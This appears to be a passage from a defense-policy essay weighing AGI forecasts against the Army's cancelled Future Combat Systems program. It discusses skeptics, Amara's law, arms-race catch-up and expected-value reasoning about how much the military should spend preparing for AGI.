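A few skeptics go much further than doubting the Army's ability to use AGI. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, political scientist Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". Lindsay argues that computers don't care about anything, so they can't replace the human judgment that gives military decisions their purpose.

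That may justify keeping people in charge of wars, but it gives little reason to expect AI to fall short on intellectual work, since a system can solve a problem without caring about it. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year after the article appeared. Lindsay also defines AGI strictly, as one system that exceeds people in every area. Someone who uses a looser definition could accept much of the argument and still expect AGI within a decade.

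### Where the comparison overreaches

The Army could end FCS by withdrawing its money, but no single customer pays for AGI development. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that cumulative investment in US data centers will reach $3 trillion by 2029, more than 150 times the highest estimate of what FCS cost. Investors can lose confidence, and Lindsay thinks a crash may not be far away. A crash would probably delay AGI, but the work would stop only if several companies and countries gave up. The Pentagon's cancellation rate therefore has almost no bearing on whether AGI will exist.

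Current AI also gives officials evidence that FCS managers didn't have. The Air Force uses one AI system to predict failures in thousands of components on more than 3,000 aircraft, and mechanics can compare its predictions with the parts that fail. FCS managers had committed to a complete brigade years before testers connected even 30 of its radios. Frequent tests of current models should also show fairly soon if progress has stalled.

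The obstacles that stopped FCS don't apply well to AGI either. Its vehicles could not carry enough armor within their weight limit, and its moving radios could not relay enough data. Neither problem affects a company training a model in a data center, though both could return if the Army wanted to run that model in a light vehicle at the front.

Some technology entrepreneurs say that weapons such as lasers run into the limits of physics, while software that coordinates existing equipment can change quickly and cheaply. Lin, who reports this view with some skepticism, classifies FCS as hardware. That is a poor fit, because the most important part of FCS was a network for coordinating everything else. The entrepreneurs are right that software is easier to change, but FCS is evidence that coordination can be the hardest part.

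FCS should therefore lower an official's confidence in fielding claims much more than in capability claims. Suppose an official starts at 50 percent on each, based on the equivalent of two successes and two failures. If FCS counts as one more failure for the fielding claim, that estimate falls to 40 percent. If it counts as a tenth of a failure for the capability claim, that estimate falls to about 49 percent. The one-tenth weight is a guess, but even a weight of one-half would lower the capability estimate only to about 44 percent.

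### Amara's law

The futurist Roy Amara said that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Lin accepts this rule and explains that early forecasts concentrate on obvious uses, some of which need other equipment that isn't ready, while less obvious uses appear later. Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defense secretary, has observed that the main military value of electricity came from radios, radar, satellites and much else, rather than from electrocuting enemy soldiers.

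The rule reconciles the failure of FCS with the success of networks in Ukraine, but it is hard to use in advance because it doesn't specify when the short run ends. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both cite it. It also works best for technologies that survived. The Navy's electric gun disappointed in the short run and was then abandoned.

Even a technology that works may not give its owner a lasting advantage. In the early 1970s the United States began putting several warheads on each missile, expecting to keep its lead for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Lin uses the term "fallacy of the last move" for the belief that an enemy won't catch up. The possibility that a rival will catch up is a good reason to doubt that AGI would settle a war, but a weaker one if AGI could improve itself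 faster than the rival could copy it.

### Preparing despite doubt

Officials can doubt a forecast and still prepare for it. Suppose the military has to cover the cost of preparing whether or not AGI arrives, and preparing would avoid a loss 20 times that cost if it does. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of AGI is above 1/20, or 5 percent. If it would avoid only a quarter of that loss, the probability has to exceed 20 percent.

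Whether FCS should change the decision also depends on how much the preparation costs. If a loss of 20 has a 50 percent probability, avoiding it is worth paying up to 10. If an official lets FCS lower that probability to 40 percent, which is probably too large a reduction, the limit falls to 8. FCS would therefore change the decision only for preparations costing between 8 and 10, since anything cheaper is worthwhile at both probabilities and anything more expensive is worthwhile at neither.

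Many useful preparations are fairly cheap. Plummer wants the Pentagon to modernize its computer systems, let troops experiment with AI, and have independent teams try to break a model before anyone uses it to choose targets. These measures would help with today's models even if AGI never arrived. Reorganizing every brigade would cost far more and could leave the Army weaker for years if the AGI forecast was wrong, as the Pentomic divisions showed.

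#### Why this reasoning can justify almost anything

If a contractor says that ignoring a threat would cost 2,000 instead of 20, spending 1 to counter it appears worthwhile even if the threat's probability is only 0.05 percent. President Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, went further and argued that missile defense was "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions" to its problems. The missile defense program spent tens of billions of dollars and deployed no weapons.

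Small probabilities make this worse because nobody can estimate them well, and few officials could tell a 2 percent threat from a 6 percent one. Suppose 20 separate threats each have a 6 percent chance of causing a loss of 20. Preparing for all of them costs 20 and avoids an expected loss of 24. If the true probability of each is 2 percent, the same preparations avoid an expected loss of only 8.

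Lindsay also warns that some stories about AGI predict opposite things at once, such as that AI will bring both order and chaos, or both certainty and confusion. Someone who accepts such a story can use it to support nearly any purchase, and contractors can sell more by warning that China might win the race.

This objection is a good reason to reject huge, unsupported estimates of the loss, but ignoring unlikely disasters altogether would be a mistake. Jervis made a similar argument about hostile states. He thought governments overestimated hostility, but that they might still be right to err on that side if trusting an enemy would do more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

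Officials can make the calculation harder to abuse by comparing each preparation with the best other use of the money, rather than with doing nothing. Preparations for AGI would then have to compete for funding with ammunition, air defense and preparations for other threats. Officials can also ask who estimated the loss and whether the proposed purchase would reduce it.

Neustadt and May recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption, and Jervis wanted decision-makers to answer that question before events occurred. An AGI doubter might agree to reconsider if a model managed a brigade's supplies through a month-long exercise with jamming, and a believer if new models went two years without getting better at long tasks. The Army could have set a similar test for FCS in 2003, such as connecting 30 moving radios before anyone designed the vehicles.
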